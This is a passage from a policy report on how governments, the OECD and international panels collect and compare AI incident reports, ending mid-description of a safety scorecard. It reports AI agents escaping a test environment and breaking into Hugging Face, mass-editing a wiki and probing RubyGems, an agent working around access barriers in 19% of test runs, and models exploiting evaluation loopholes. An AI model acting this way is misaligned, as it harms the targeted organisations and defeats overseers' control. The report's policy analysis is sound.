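Independent researchers uncovered the German wiki case and another at RubyGems, an online software registry, through their own investigations. On the wiki, researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). In September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the registry, but said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit anything.

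Euractiv reported on 18 September that OpenAI had filed no incident report on RubyGems. It also said that OpenAI had not reported the wiki, which conflicts with other accounts. When journalists asked about the wiki, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, and TNW and ABC Color understood him to mean a report on the wiki. He may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported the wiki, because the Commission publishes neither the reports nor a list of them.

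If Euractiv is right, OpenAI reported only the most serious of the three cases. Euractiv suggests the company interprets "serious incident" fairly narrowly, and the Act does not clearly define how serious an incident must be.

These cases also show a weakness in any reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident. A company with poor monitoring learns of fewer incidents, so it has fewer deadlines to meet. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report problems. California lets members of the public report incidents through the Cal OES portal, but the office only has to review developers' reports.

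In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That description fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it would not obviously cover the wiki, which anyone could edit.

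### Counting incidents from the news

Because official reports are confidential, most public figures on AI incidents come from journalism. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find news articles about AI and sort them into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said in February 2026 that the monthly average had risen from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025 (Digital Watch, *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, 2026).

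Reported events increased 3.5-fold over three years, but harm may have increased by a quite different amount. Journalists write far more about AI than they did in 2022. If the share of events that reach the news doubled over that period, actual events increased about 1.8-fold.

The same event can also appear more than once. The attack on Hugging Face led to at least four entries:

- On 21 July, the break-in itself, in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).
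- On 28 July, the break-in again, now with four other platforms, in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026).
- On 19 August, the pause in development that followed, in OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026).
- On 23 August, an investigation by the state of Alabama and breaches by several companies' models, in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

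An AI system writes the summaries, and each entry carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The entries are useful for finding news coverage, but counting them gives four incidents where a regulator might count one or two.

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, relies more on people. Anyone can submit a news article or other public report, and editors group reports about the same event under one number. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, while the OECD's average for 2025 works out to nearly 3,900 a year. Most of this gap must come from the different methods, since the figures are only a year apart.

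Both sources miss incidents that journalists don't cover. A fake video of a politician will probably make the news within hours. Cedar's tool could rank Black applicants too low for years without any news coverage, and thousands of agents used the German wiki for weeks before anybody wrote about it. The databases are therefore good for finding examples but poor for estimating how common a kind of harm is.

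The OECD has also published a common framework for reporting incidents, which would give official reports and databases the same structure. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, and covers what happened, how severe the harm was, who suffered it and what the AI system was for. If California, New York and the AI Office all used it, they could compare their records without converting them first. But using the framework is voluntary, it sets no deadlines, and it doesn't oblige companies to report anything beyond what the law already requires of them.

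### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. The Alder case would have been a near miss if the hospital's software had blocked the agent from wiping the records. Reports of near misses are useful because near misses usually outnumber disasters. If one dangerous attempt in 50 succeeds, a regulator that hears only about the successes misses 49 of every 50 chances to spot the problem.

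Neither California nor the EU requires a report on a near miss alone. In California, Alder would not have to report the attempt unless it fell into the category for deception. Under the EU code, Alder would have to consider the attempt in its own risk assessment. If a serious incident followed, Alder's report would have to include any patterns in earlier near misses that seemed connected.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have voluntarily agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found few details about how they use the agreement. In late 2025 it also found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American developers it examined. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an internal framework intended to speed up its reporting of misalignment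 and disclosed several more cases.

A legal duty to report incidents could produce too many reports. Astra worked around a warning or an access barrier in 19% of runs in one OpenAI test. If a law treated every such event as a near miss, companies could file thousands of reports a week, and staff might overlook the few that mattered. Arnold and Llerena suggest collecting less urgent events in periodic reports, which companies could anonymise and combine. They would base the duty on whether the information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This standard would cover an agent that finds a new way out of a secure test, but not a familiar event such as an agent retrying a blocked command.

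### Confidentiality and the fear of liability

The usual model for near-miss reporting is aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system to which pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the reports. The US aviation regulator agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, except after accidents and crimes. It also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports.

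Several features of this system would be hard to copy:

- Aviation has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters, so removing a name usually protects the person. Frontier developers are too few for this to work as well.
- Pilots report partly to protect their licences. AI developers have no licence to lose, and a waiver of California's maximum fine of $1 million would mean little to a company worth hundreds of billions.
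- NASA can't punish anyone. In California the Attorney General, who enforces the law, is also one of the officials who may pass incident reports on to others.
- The immunity excludes crimes. If a person had broken into Hugging Face, it would have been one, so a similar exception could remove protection from the incidents that regulators most want to hear about.

A better equivalent might be a reporting system for employees. An engineer who saw an AI agent escape could report it confidentially to a body with no power to fine the company, much as pilots report to NASA. There would still be few potential reporters, but more than if only companies could report.

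The fear of liability is reasonable. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the attack "one of 80 known incidents" and alleged that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Other companies may conclude that a detailed public account would help prosecutors build a case. But Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did, so silence would also have been risky.

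Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission's reporting template takes the same position, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This protection is much weaker than aviation's immunity, because a company can still face a fine or, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* points out, civil claims from the people affected. Full immunity would go too far, since a developer could then escape the consequences of careless testing by reporting the incident. A reasonable compromise would be to protect prompt reports of near misses from use in enforcement, while leaving companies liable for harm to others.

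Confidentiality also prevents other developers from learning from the reports. California may share reports with its legislature, its governor and the federal government. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the Commission to share information with countries outside the EU under confidentiality agreements.

The Californian public will have to rely on the anonymised yearly summary. Cal OES does not appear to have issued the first one yet. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 January 2027, although the law's wording, "beginning January 1, 2027", may allow the office more time. The summary will cover only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. The summary for 2026 will leave out the attack on Hugging Face, the year's best-known AI incident, if officials keep to their view that it did not meet the threshold.

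## The OECD reporting framework for the G7 code of conduct

Under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework, organisations in many countries voluntarily answer the same questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers on one website. Companies send most of the other reports described so far to a single government, or publish them in a form they chose themselves. By 30 November 2026 the OECD listed 60 HAIP reports, from organisations as different as Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea.

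### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. Through this process, they issued a code of conduct later that year with 11 voluntary actions for developers of advanced AI. These include identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly on their systems and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

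The code did not include a way to monitor who followed it. In March 2024 the G7 committed to creating one and turned to the OECD for help. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the finished framework on 7 February 2025.

The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions and links them to the code's numbered actions.

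| Section | Questions | Example of a topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation classifies risks and tests its models |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | How it limits harmful bias and protects model weights |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | What it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether it shares information about incidents |
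| 5. Content authentication | 2 | How users can tell that they are dealing with AI |
| 6. Research and investment | 4 | What research it funds on safety and fairness |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | How it works with civil society on global problems |

Only one question takes a yes or no, and organisations can answer the rest at any length. The questions name bias and misuse, but not misalignment, loss of control or extinction. A developer can still raise these subjects in a general answer. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for instance, describes capability thresholds for "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

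Section 7 mostly covers the benefits of AI, such as education projects and work towards the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, although readers would naturally look there for international collaboration. Some of the answers are barely relevant. For example, when asked whether it prioritises projects that support those goals, Anthropic pointed to a page about its public benefit work and to its method for aligning models with human values.

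Companies describe their collaboration on safety mainly in section 1. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists eight standards bodies and industry groups that the company contributes to, and mentions its August 2024 agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes. These details show that the relationships exist, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether either institute's findings ever changed a release.

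### What the OECD checks

To take part in the first round, an organisation had to be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. It also had to answer every question and attest that its answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff checked that the organisation was eligible, that it had left no question blank and that its links worked. They did not check whether the answers were true, and the OECD warns that by listing an organisation it does not endorse the organisation's practices or certify that they comply with the code. Taking part also doesn't count as compliance with other frameworks, so a company still has to meet its legal reporting duties.

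The rules contained one sanction, which let the OECD remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting in a way that didn't match its report. But OECD staff don't examine the substance of reports, so someone else would usually have to notice the mismatch first.

On 9 April 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) covered criticism of Google for releasing a model without a model card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told the magazine that Google had promised such reports several times, including when it pledged to follow the G7 code. Nine days later, the OECD published Google's HAIP report, which gave the company's own account of its practices and did not mention the dispute.

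### Two answers about testing

In question 1c, the OECD asks how an organisation tests whether a model is fit to move beyond the development stage. The question is a good test of how well the framework allows comparison because it concerns a specific decision. OpenAI and Google both answered it at some length in April 2025.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks the model to find weaknesses | Experts, automated systems and an external network | Two internal teams, AI agents and outsiders, including at public hacking events |
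| Number of outside testers | More than 100 for GPT-4o, speaking 45 languages | Not given |
| Outside evaluators named | American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research | None |
| Risks named | Scheming, autonomy and AI research, in tests of its o1 model | Self-proliferation, offensive cybersecurity, child safety and persuasion |
| Result that would stop a model | Not given | Not given |

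According to these answers, both companies combine human and automated attacks and involve outsiders. OpenAI's answer is easier to check because METR and Apollo could contradict it. But the table doesn't show which company tests more thoroughly. Google may have used more outside testers than OpenAI or far fewer. OpenAI chose GPT-4o as its example and might have used fewer testers for other models.

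The last row matters most. The OECD asked for something close to the result that would have kept a model in development, and neither company gives one. Both come closer elsewhere in their reports. OpenAI refers to the safeguards that its High and Critical ratings require, and Google describes an "alert threshold" for when a model may be about to reach one of its critical levels. Neither report includes the scores behind these rules.

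Anthropic answers the same question with a single sentence that directs readers to a section of its website. Most of its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) consists of such pointers. This is practical because one text can count towards several commitments. On Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page, for example, a single entry about risk management counts towards the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and two other pledges.

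The drawback is that Anthropic can change the page after the OECD has published the report. Its 2025 answers refer several times to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten, including the promise to pause. A reader who follows those references today may therefore find a policy that didn't exist when Anthropic submitted its answers.

A short answer can lead to better information than a long one. On harmful bias, OpenAI wrote several paragraphs, mostly about filtering violent, sexual and personal material out of its training data, and gave no measure of bias. Anthropic wrote one sentence, which pointed to a page with its bias test results.

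### What the first round showed

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. By September it had 20, which the OECD paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analyses. Five more arrived by the end of the year, making 25 in the first round.

The OECD's summary of the analysis, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes many ways to identify risks. Some organisations assess effects on society as a whole, while others examine the dangers of a single application. Many combine measurements with expert judgement. Developers of highly capable models use capability thresholds, and larger technology firms tend to have more advanced evaluation methods.

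Many organisations reported that they attack their own systems to find weaknesses and use AI tools to help. They also reported testing in secure environments and releasing systems in stages. Few organisations had gone beyond pilots of technical markers for AI-generated content, and cooperation with civil society was less developed than cooperation with governments and universities.

Larger companies often focus on systemic risks. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* uses this term more broadly than EU law does and includes societal bias and large-scale misuse.

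These findings are a fair guide to what 20 willing organisations chose to report. They are much weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because a company with poor practices could decline to take part. The OECD also says that investment in safety is growing and governance is expanding, but it had only one round of unverified reports and no earlier ones to compare them with.

Several participants found the exercise useful internally, because technical, legal and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. This benefit doesn't depend on anyone reading the report. The same participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and discourage others from taking part. They have a point, since a company that admits a gap could rank below one that hides it in vague language.

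### Brookings' assessment

In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) assessed the first round of reports for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They read 24 of the 25 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and received 110 survey responses. They recruited respondents through channels such as LinkedIn and mailing lists, so the survey doesn't represent the whole AI industry.

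Their main criticism is that the reports are hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on specific models. About a third relied heavily on links. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and their length bore little relation to an organisation's importance. Bogen and colleagues list 60 pages for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI, 28 for Google, 14 for the South Korean school and 10 for Anthropic.

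The answers were also hard to verify. Most organisations didn't clearly distinguish what they already did from what they planned to do. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. Bogen and colleagues blame this partly on the questions, many of which ask whether an organisation does something rather than exactly what it does. They also suggest that the companies under the most scrutiny may give the least detail and refer readers to documents they control. Anthropic's report fits this description, although the material it refers readers to on bias shows that those documents can contain more than a direct answer would.

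Bogen and colleagues recommend a mix of structured and open questions, more numbers, and a record of which parts of a report an outsider has audited. They also want organisations to update their reports after a major change or incident rather than on a fixed schedule. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The study discloses both ties, and there is little sign that they softened its criticism of large developers.

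The study also presents the case for flexibility, which is that a uniform questionnaire could be irrelevant to some organisations, impossible for them to answer, or even misleading. TELUS Digital, a Canadian service company, marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. Data Privacy and AI, a tiny German consultancy, used its report to describe how it advises clients. Neither could have answered detailed questions about training a frontier model.

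Organisations also write for different readers. Some want to show governments that they follow international norms, while others want to reassure business customers or the public, according to interviews described in the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. A customer might want to know who is responsible if a product fails, but that information is of little use to a regulator worried about biological weapons.

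### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems built by others), so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Cedar, the invented employer with a biased screening tool, would be a deployer and could concentrate on how it uses the tool. Under the first version, it would have had to respond to a question about protecting unreleased model weights, although it has none.

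The new version is also simpler and more structured, mainly to help small and medium-sized firms, and it covers AI agents. Organisations can refer to tests and tools in an existing OECD catalogue, according to the OECD (2026). This could make some answers easier to compare, because companies that cite the same catalogue entry are referring to the same test or tool.

These changes address several of the complaints about the first round, but the OECD's list of main changes doesn't include quantitative results or a record of outside audits. Some of the companies that fill in the questionnaire also helped revise it. Microsoft, for example, said it contributed to the task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia. Companies know which questions are impractical to answer, but they also have an interest in avoiding awkward ones.

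### Pledges and reports

More than 50 organisations had pledged to report under version 2.0 when the OECD announced it. They included the frontier developers OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere, but not Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

The pledges did not reliably predict who would report. On 2 October, the OECD published reports from OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, but also one from Anthropic, and Google appears to have reported again as well. By 30 November, only about 20 of the organisations that pledged had published a 2026 report. Amazon and Mistral were among those that had not, although some may still be preparing theirs. Meta, which also refused to sign the EU's code of practice, has never submitted a report, and neither has xAI. No Chinese organisation appears on the list.

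The OECD received 35 reports in 2026, up from 25 in the first round. About 16 of the first 25 organisations returned. Much of the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency and went from no reports to ten. Most of the newcomers are not frontier developers. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers.

Annual updating has been less successful. The first round's rules required a new report at least every 12 months, but almost 18 months passed between the first and second reports from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The OECD now only invites organisations to update their reports every year. Even a year is a long time for a frontier developer. OpenAI's first report uses GPT-4o and o1 as examples, and the company had released Astra by the time the second appeared.

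### Can the framework be both broad and demanding?

Supporters of the voluntary approach expect it to become stricter with use. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* compares the framework to the bodies that coordinate the internet, whose voluntary arrangements gradually became reference points for everyone. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company loses very little by giving the OECD a vague answer, while ignoring internet standards soon leaves its products unable to work with anyone else's.

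Wide participation is still useful, because far more organisations use AI than train frontier models, and many of them have no other reason to explain publicly how they manage its risks. But it adds little to what is known about catastrophic risk, and more reports from transport operators and consultancies wouldn't make up for a missing one from Meta or xAI.

Version 2.0 lets the OECD ask model developers harder questions without burdening anyone else, which makes this trade-off easier to resolve. The OECD could ask how many outsiders tested the company's latest model, for how many days, and what result would have stopped the release. OpenAI and Google could both answer these questions in three lines, and readers could compare the answers.

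More demanding questions could lead developers to stop taking part, but asking little of them hasn't guaranteed participation either. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework's first version had submitted a report. They suggest that governments could offer a stronger incentive by taking the reports into account when buying AI systems.

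The OECD's next review will cover reports received by 1 September 2026, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. It does not appear to have published the review yet. A second round of reports from many of the same organisations will let the OECD look for changes over time, although differences between the two questionnaires will make some of those changes hard to interpret.

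## Joint assessments by governments and scientists

Each organisation that answers the OECD's questionnaire describes only its own practices. To judge how dangerous AI is overall, a government needs someone to combine the evidence from all developers and from independent researchers. Two international panels of scientists now do this. Governments also test models together, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents.

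### How scientists write the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* began at the Bletchley summit in 2023, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and leads a writing team of more than 30 people. The British government's AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

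Specialists comment on early drafts of individual parts. The writers then send a combined draft to three groups: an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility for the text. The advisory panel gives only technical feedback, so a government can't veto a finding through its nominee. Bengio and colleagues list 32 countries and organisations that nominated someone to the panel, including China, India and the EU but not the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

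Those three companies also reviewed the draft, as did Meta, but xAI and DeepSeek don't appear among the reviewers. Company reviewers can correct mistakes about their own models. They could also press for gentler wording, although the writers don't have to agree to it.

The contributors don't have to agree with each other. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a normal technology. According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including Bengio. Where the evidence doesn't settle a question, the writers can set out several possibilities. For example, they consider it plausible that AI progress will slow down by 2030, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. For the 2026 edition, they also used scenarios and forecasts from the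 OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its writers can point out that safeguards fail against skilled attackers, but they can't advise governments to require better ones. This makes it easier for countries with very different AI laws to support the report. Still, a whole chapter describes ways of managing the risks, and readers can often guess which ones the writers find promising.

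### Wording the uncertainty

The report's statement on biological weapons is carefully worded. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing "could not rule out the possibility" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. They don't claim that any model has helped a novice, or would, so a headline such as "AI can help amateurs build bioweapons" would overstate the finding.

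The wording is firmer for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery. Bengio and colleagues say it is well documented that these harms occur, but add that systematic data on how common and severe they are is limited.

Much of the evidence on loss of control is indirect. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell tests apart from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They conclude that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". These findings are a reason to put less trust in reassuring test results, including those that suggest loss of control is still far off, but they are not evidence that any model has escaped human control.

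Such statements go out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out in February, and by July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. To keep up between editions, the team publishes shorter "key updates", which follow the same rule against policy recommendations. The second of the two updates published between the first and second editions came out in November 2025 and covered only safeguards and risk management. According to the *Second key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, its main findings were that protections against misuse had improved but were still fragile against sophisticated attacks, and that outsiders found it difficult to verify companies' commitments.

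A fast update can be less precise than a full report. In its summary of the November update, the department wrote that 12 companies published safety frameworks in 2025. Three months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the full report that 12 had "published or updated" one, which is more accurate because several frameworks, including Anthropic's, dated from before 2025.

### The network of government institutes

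Bengio and colleagues mostly summarise existing research. Government institutes can produce new evidence by testing models, and ten of them cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

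The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes how it changed its name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. The new name omits "safety", and the members now present their work as the science of measurement, which they hope will encourage businesses to adopt AI as well as make it safer.

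The members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance on good practice. The guidance is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and record what happened. Much of it addresses problems the members had already encountered in their own joint tests.

### What the joint tests found

The network ran its first three joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third and largest tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Its organisers were more interested in how to run such tests than in the scores, and they published the results without naming the models.

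Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. France and Kenya wrote some of the tasks, and several countries translated the material and had people check the results in their own languages.

Agents performed poorly in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Their pass rate was about 40% in English, and the best rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. An earlier exercise on ordinary conversations produced rates of up to about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the gap doesn't measure how much more dangerous agents are, but it suggests that a model that behaves well in conversation may not behave well when it can act.

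Models were only slightly safer in English overall, and some were less safe in English than in other languages on certain risks. A company that tests only in English could therefore miss problems in other languages, but it can't assume that its models are safest in English.

Translation created difficulties because agents use tools as well as read instructions. For example, a task in Korean might involve a tool called "send_payment". If the testers leave the name in English, the agent has to work in two languages. If they translate it, the tool may no longer work as expected. Either choice could change the score without changing how safe the model is.

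The institutes also used two AI models to judge whether the agents had behaved safely, and the models' verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. For most languages, the AI judges were more lenient. As a hypothetical example, if human reviewers passed 40 of 100 cases and an AI judge disagreed on 28, always by being too lenient, it would pass 68. A model that failed most cases would then look fairly safe. This is probably the exercise's most useful result for readers of companies' model reports, since many companies use AI judges for them.

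A pass-or-fail result could also mislead people. For example, an agent might try to send money to a fraudster and cause no harm only because the payment tool broke. The institutes therefore recommend examining each step the agent takes and, where possible, its reasoning.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They began with identical settings and then varied them. One model became less accurate as the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other barely changed. Doubling the amount of text the models could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), added almost no successes.

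Faults in the test environment mattered more. The models ran into software bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. If a model fails 60 of 100 tasks and hits a bug on 40% of those, 24 failures are in doubt, and its true score could be from 40% to 64%. UK AISI notes that the tasks were still solvable in other ways, so the true score is probably well below the top of that range. Two institutes that treated these failures differently could still report quite different scores for the same model.

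### The United Nations panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly resolved to create its own scientific panel with a broader subject, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve until February 2029 and must report every year, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against and China voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

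The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) was released on 1 July. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The report covers benefits as well as risks. Its topics include the economy, security, the environment, human rights, democracy and child safety, according to UN News (2026), and some of these are subjects that Bengio's other report dropped. The panel warned that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Its first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

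The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of meetings where governments and others can discuss the panel's findings. The UN chose Geneva for the first meeting, in July 2026. At a UN conference on AI there on 6 July, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that "we may be the last generation able to set the terms" for living with machines, Axios reported. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel can make binding rules.

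Governments have much less say over what the UN's AI panel publishes than over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), to which it is often compared. IPCC scientists write the chapters, and government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI panel decides on its own text, as Bengio's writing team does for the *International AI Safety Report*. Line-by-line approval makes it harder for a government to disown the summary later. It would also let the United States or China hold up a sentence it disliked, and a long negotiation would make a report on AI out of date before it appeared. For now, independence is worth more than government approval, although it leaves governments such as the United States, which voted against the panel, free to ignore the findings.

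### The channel between the United States and China

After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, also announced a direct dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in terminology.

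| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. The difference could matter later because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and no incident so far has involved such a system.

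China's commerce ministry said Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the talks as part of the two countries' trade negotiations and had already held a first session by late September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

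Progress since then is hard to judge. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the details of the channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Xi called for closer coordination on safety, while Trump rejected any "globalist regulation". Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government appears to have announced that the November session of the dialogue took place.

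The two sides also need to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. If an American company's agent entered a hospital server in Shanghai and copied a file, Triolo's trigger would require a warning to Beijing, but Chan's would require one only if the intrusion also disrupted the hospital.

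Triolo adds that each government first needs a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents, since it can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. The United States has no such federal law, and Californian officials believe their state's law didn't require a report even on the Hugging Face attack. The US government could therefore learn of a similar attack on a Chinese company from the news, at the same time as the Chinese government.

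### Shared methods, separate results

So far, collaboration has mainly helped governments understand the published evidence and learn how to produce more of it. Officials in many countries can cite the same summary of the research, and institutes can compare their test settings before they compare scores. This is especially useful for countries without a large institute of their own.

There is much less evidence that governments exchange confidential results. The third joint exercise used public tests and hid the names of the models. Bessent described an exchange of testing practices with China, not findings. Within the network, the Canadian institute has argued for as much openness as possible but also for "selective disclosure", meaning that dangerous details such as data on biological weapons or successful jailbreaks are withheld. That rule is sensible for publication, but it doesn't cover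 how one institute could get those details from another.

Some exchanges may be happening in secret, but they seem limited, since in 2026 the European Commission learned from the press about some incidents involving American companies' agents. Incident reports would be a good place to start, because they already exist and a warning is only useful if it arrives early. If the Commission had passed on what OpenAI told it in July about the Hugging Face attack, Australian officials could have checked their own systems almost six weeks before they heard about the Medicare portal.

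## Scorecards that compare companies

Scorecards compare companies by name. Government institutes left the models' names out when they published their joint tests, so nobody can use those results to choose between companies. The people who compile scorecards draw on safety frameworks, model reports, company policies and press coverage. The AI Safety Index grades safety practices, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose. The two indexes cover many of the same companies but don't always rank them the same way.

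### From documents to grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, still listed the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index as the current one on 2 December 2026. The institute produced the grades in four steps:

1. It chose nine companies, mainly by how capable their models were on a public leaderboard in April, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one.
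2. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June. They also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.
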